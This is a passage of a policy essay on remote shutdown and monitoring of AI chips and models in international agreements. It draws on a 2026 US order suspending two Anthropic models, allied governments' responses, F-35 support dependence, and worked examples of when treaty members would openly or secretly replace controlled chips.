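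Monitoring can also push states towards making their own chips. Tang and Tran argue that stricter conditions on the sale or rental of American chips raise security concerns in the buying country and give it a reason to rely on its own computing power. More monitoring may therefore shorten the time that buyers depend on American chips, which is what gives the United States its influence. China's complaint about the H20 was about tracking as well as shutdown, so an agreement that relied on monitoring alone might lead some members to look for replacements, although they would lose less by keeping monitored chips than by keeping chips that could be shut down.

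### The American order that cut off two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not block only foreign nationals on a shared cloud service, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

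The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the problem minor. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

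The order cut off access to models but did not disable any chips. Customers could still run their own machines and use Anthropic's other models. It resembled a cloud company suspending an account much more than a treaty member refusing to renew an operating licence. It wasn't aimed at any particular country, but it gave allied governments direct experience of losing an important American technology without notice.

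Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded within two days by warning of the danger of relying too much on American providers, according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). The G7 summit of major democracies opened in France the next day. Representatives of several members asked the US commerce secretary about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allies access to the best American models. Britain asked for an exemption from the ban but did not get one, according to DW. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, asked the United States not to keep the technology to itself and warned that France would not buy American companies' models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch".

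Most of these governments asked for access before they talked about replacement. Macron's threat to buy elsewhere could work only if American companies and officials heard it, which is a good reason to make it in public. Seeking access doesn't conflict with seeking a replacement, since a government can use an American model while it pays for a domestic one.

Actual spending is harder to attribute to the order. On 16 June, a British minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but governments don't usually put together a programme of that size in four days. A British parliamentary committee responded more clearly in July. It said the American restrictions had shown that even allies could cut the country off from critical technology, and it called for a clear strategy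 on domestic capabilities, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

The European Commission also presented a package of technology laws in June. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (Chavez 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). The proposed rules would sort cloud and AI services into four levels, from services located in the European Union to those with a supply chain free of foreign interference. Public agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work. The Commission must have started drafting the rules long before the June order, so they are better evidence of an older worry about American power than of a response to that order.

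Chavez doubts that European ownership of services would protect Europe from a cut-off, because a European company may still run American models on American chips. Chavez would prefer the United States to bind itself to rules on when it may cut off an ally. In ordinary cases it would give the ally notice and a chance to fix the problem, and essential public services would keep running even after a cut-off. These rules resemble a treaty term that lets members use a shutdown switch only after a breach.

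The United States has given up one such power over GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, and did so openly. Removing the ability to cut off a technology may therefore not persuade other states to keep relying on it, but they have little reason to hide their replacements.

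### Fighter jets that need American support

In 2025, a rumour spread that the United States had built a kill switch into the F-35, a fighter jet that many of its allies fly. Kellerman quotes the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose sources said there was no such switch. But the jet needs constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data. A former US defence official told Farrell and Newman that all of this "flows back through the United States", which could block it.

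A supplier can disrupt a buyer's F-35s or licensed chips just by withholding support or licence renewals. The jets would become less useful over time, while chips with daily licences would stop within a day. In March 2025, Canada publicly ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s, though its trade dispute with the United States at the time gave it other reasons to reconsider.

### When replacing a chip becomes a breach

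These governments could look for replacements openly because no treaty required them to keep American chips, models or aircraft. Openness also helped them, since Chinese chipmakers can plan new factories more confidently if they know the government will steer customers towards them, and European companies can prepare bids for contracts they know are coming.

An agreement with a remote shutdown system could make the same precaution unlawful. If the agreement required members to keep their AI chips under shared control, a state that installed uncontrolled chips would breach it, whatever the reason. A public suggestion like the one China's Ministry of State Security made in July 2025 could then be evidence of a planned violation. A government that still wanted the protection would have to arrange it secretly, and other members would no longer have the speeches, draft laws and purchasing rules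 that now show what states are doing.

If an agreement controlled only imported chips and left members free to make their own without locks, a state could replace its imported chips lawfully and probably publicly, which would slowly remove the threat of shutdown. In the worked example with an 80 per cent chance of shutdown, open withdrawal becomes better than staying once the state has replaced more than 37.5 per cent of its chips. The other members would see this coming and could renegotiate, but they couldn't call it cheating.

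A stricter agreement would let members change suppliers only if every new chip had the same controls. A state could still replace Nvidia chips with Chinese ones for industrial reasons, but this would not protect it from a shutdown. A state that feared a shutdown would then have a reason to cheat.

Negotiators might compromise by letting each member keep a declared reserve of chips that inspectors could monitor but nobody else could disable. Suppose the reserve in the worked example is 20 per cent of the state's chips, the chance of shutdown is 80 per cent and the chance of detection is 20 per cent. If the state can still protect at most 80 per cent of its chips, including the reserve, open withdrawal is worth −14 and secret exit about −0.6, so it stays. A loyal member would hide more chips as insurance only if it thought the chance of an unprovoked shutdown was above about 31 per cent, compared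 with 23 per cent without the reserve. But once the reserve passes about 24 per cent, secret exit becomes worthwhile, because the state has less to hide and less to lose if inspectors catch it.

A reserve would also be dangerous. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a fifth of the chips could complete a training run at the draft superintelligence treaty's limit in about 14 hours, so inspectors would have to watch the reserve closely.

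This evidence comes from cases that became public, so it would not include a government that secretly stockpiled alternative chips in 2025. The safest conclusion is that states often replace technology openly when they are allowed to. We can only guess how many would continue in secret if a treaty forbade it.

### States that may never accept the switch

The same events also support a different prediction, that a state able to replace its suppliers openly will do so before joining a treaty, or will refuse to join at all. Beijing questioned Nvidia over a remote shutdown switch that nobody had shown to exist. It might be even less willing to sign a treaty that created a real one. If China refused to join for that reason, it would have no treaty obligations to violate in secret.

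States would have plenty of time to prepare, since Petrie and Aarne expect controlled chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones. A government that disliked the controls could use that time to expand its own chip industry without breaking any promise. If it later joined an agreement covering all AI chips, it would have to put its own chips under control or leave some out of its first declaration.

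However, the H20 dispute was about a switch that only the United States would have controlled. A treaty could give China equal power over American chips, and Chinese leaders might accept a switch on those terms even if they would never accept one from a supplier. The June order doesn't settle the question either. America's allies had no comparable power over American AI, and several of them asked for reliable access to the models that Washington had just cut off.

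China still seems more likely to refuse to join the treaty than to join and then secretly replace most of its chips, at least while it can build up its own supply openly. The argument about secrecy applies better to a state that joins while it depends on imported chips and later becomes able to replace them. By then the treaty would forbid the precautions that China could take openly in 2025.
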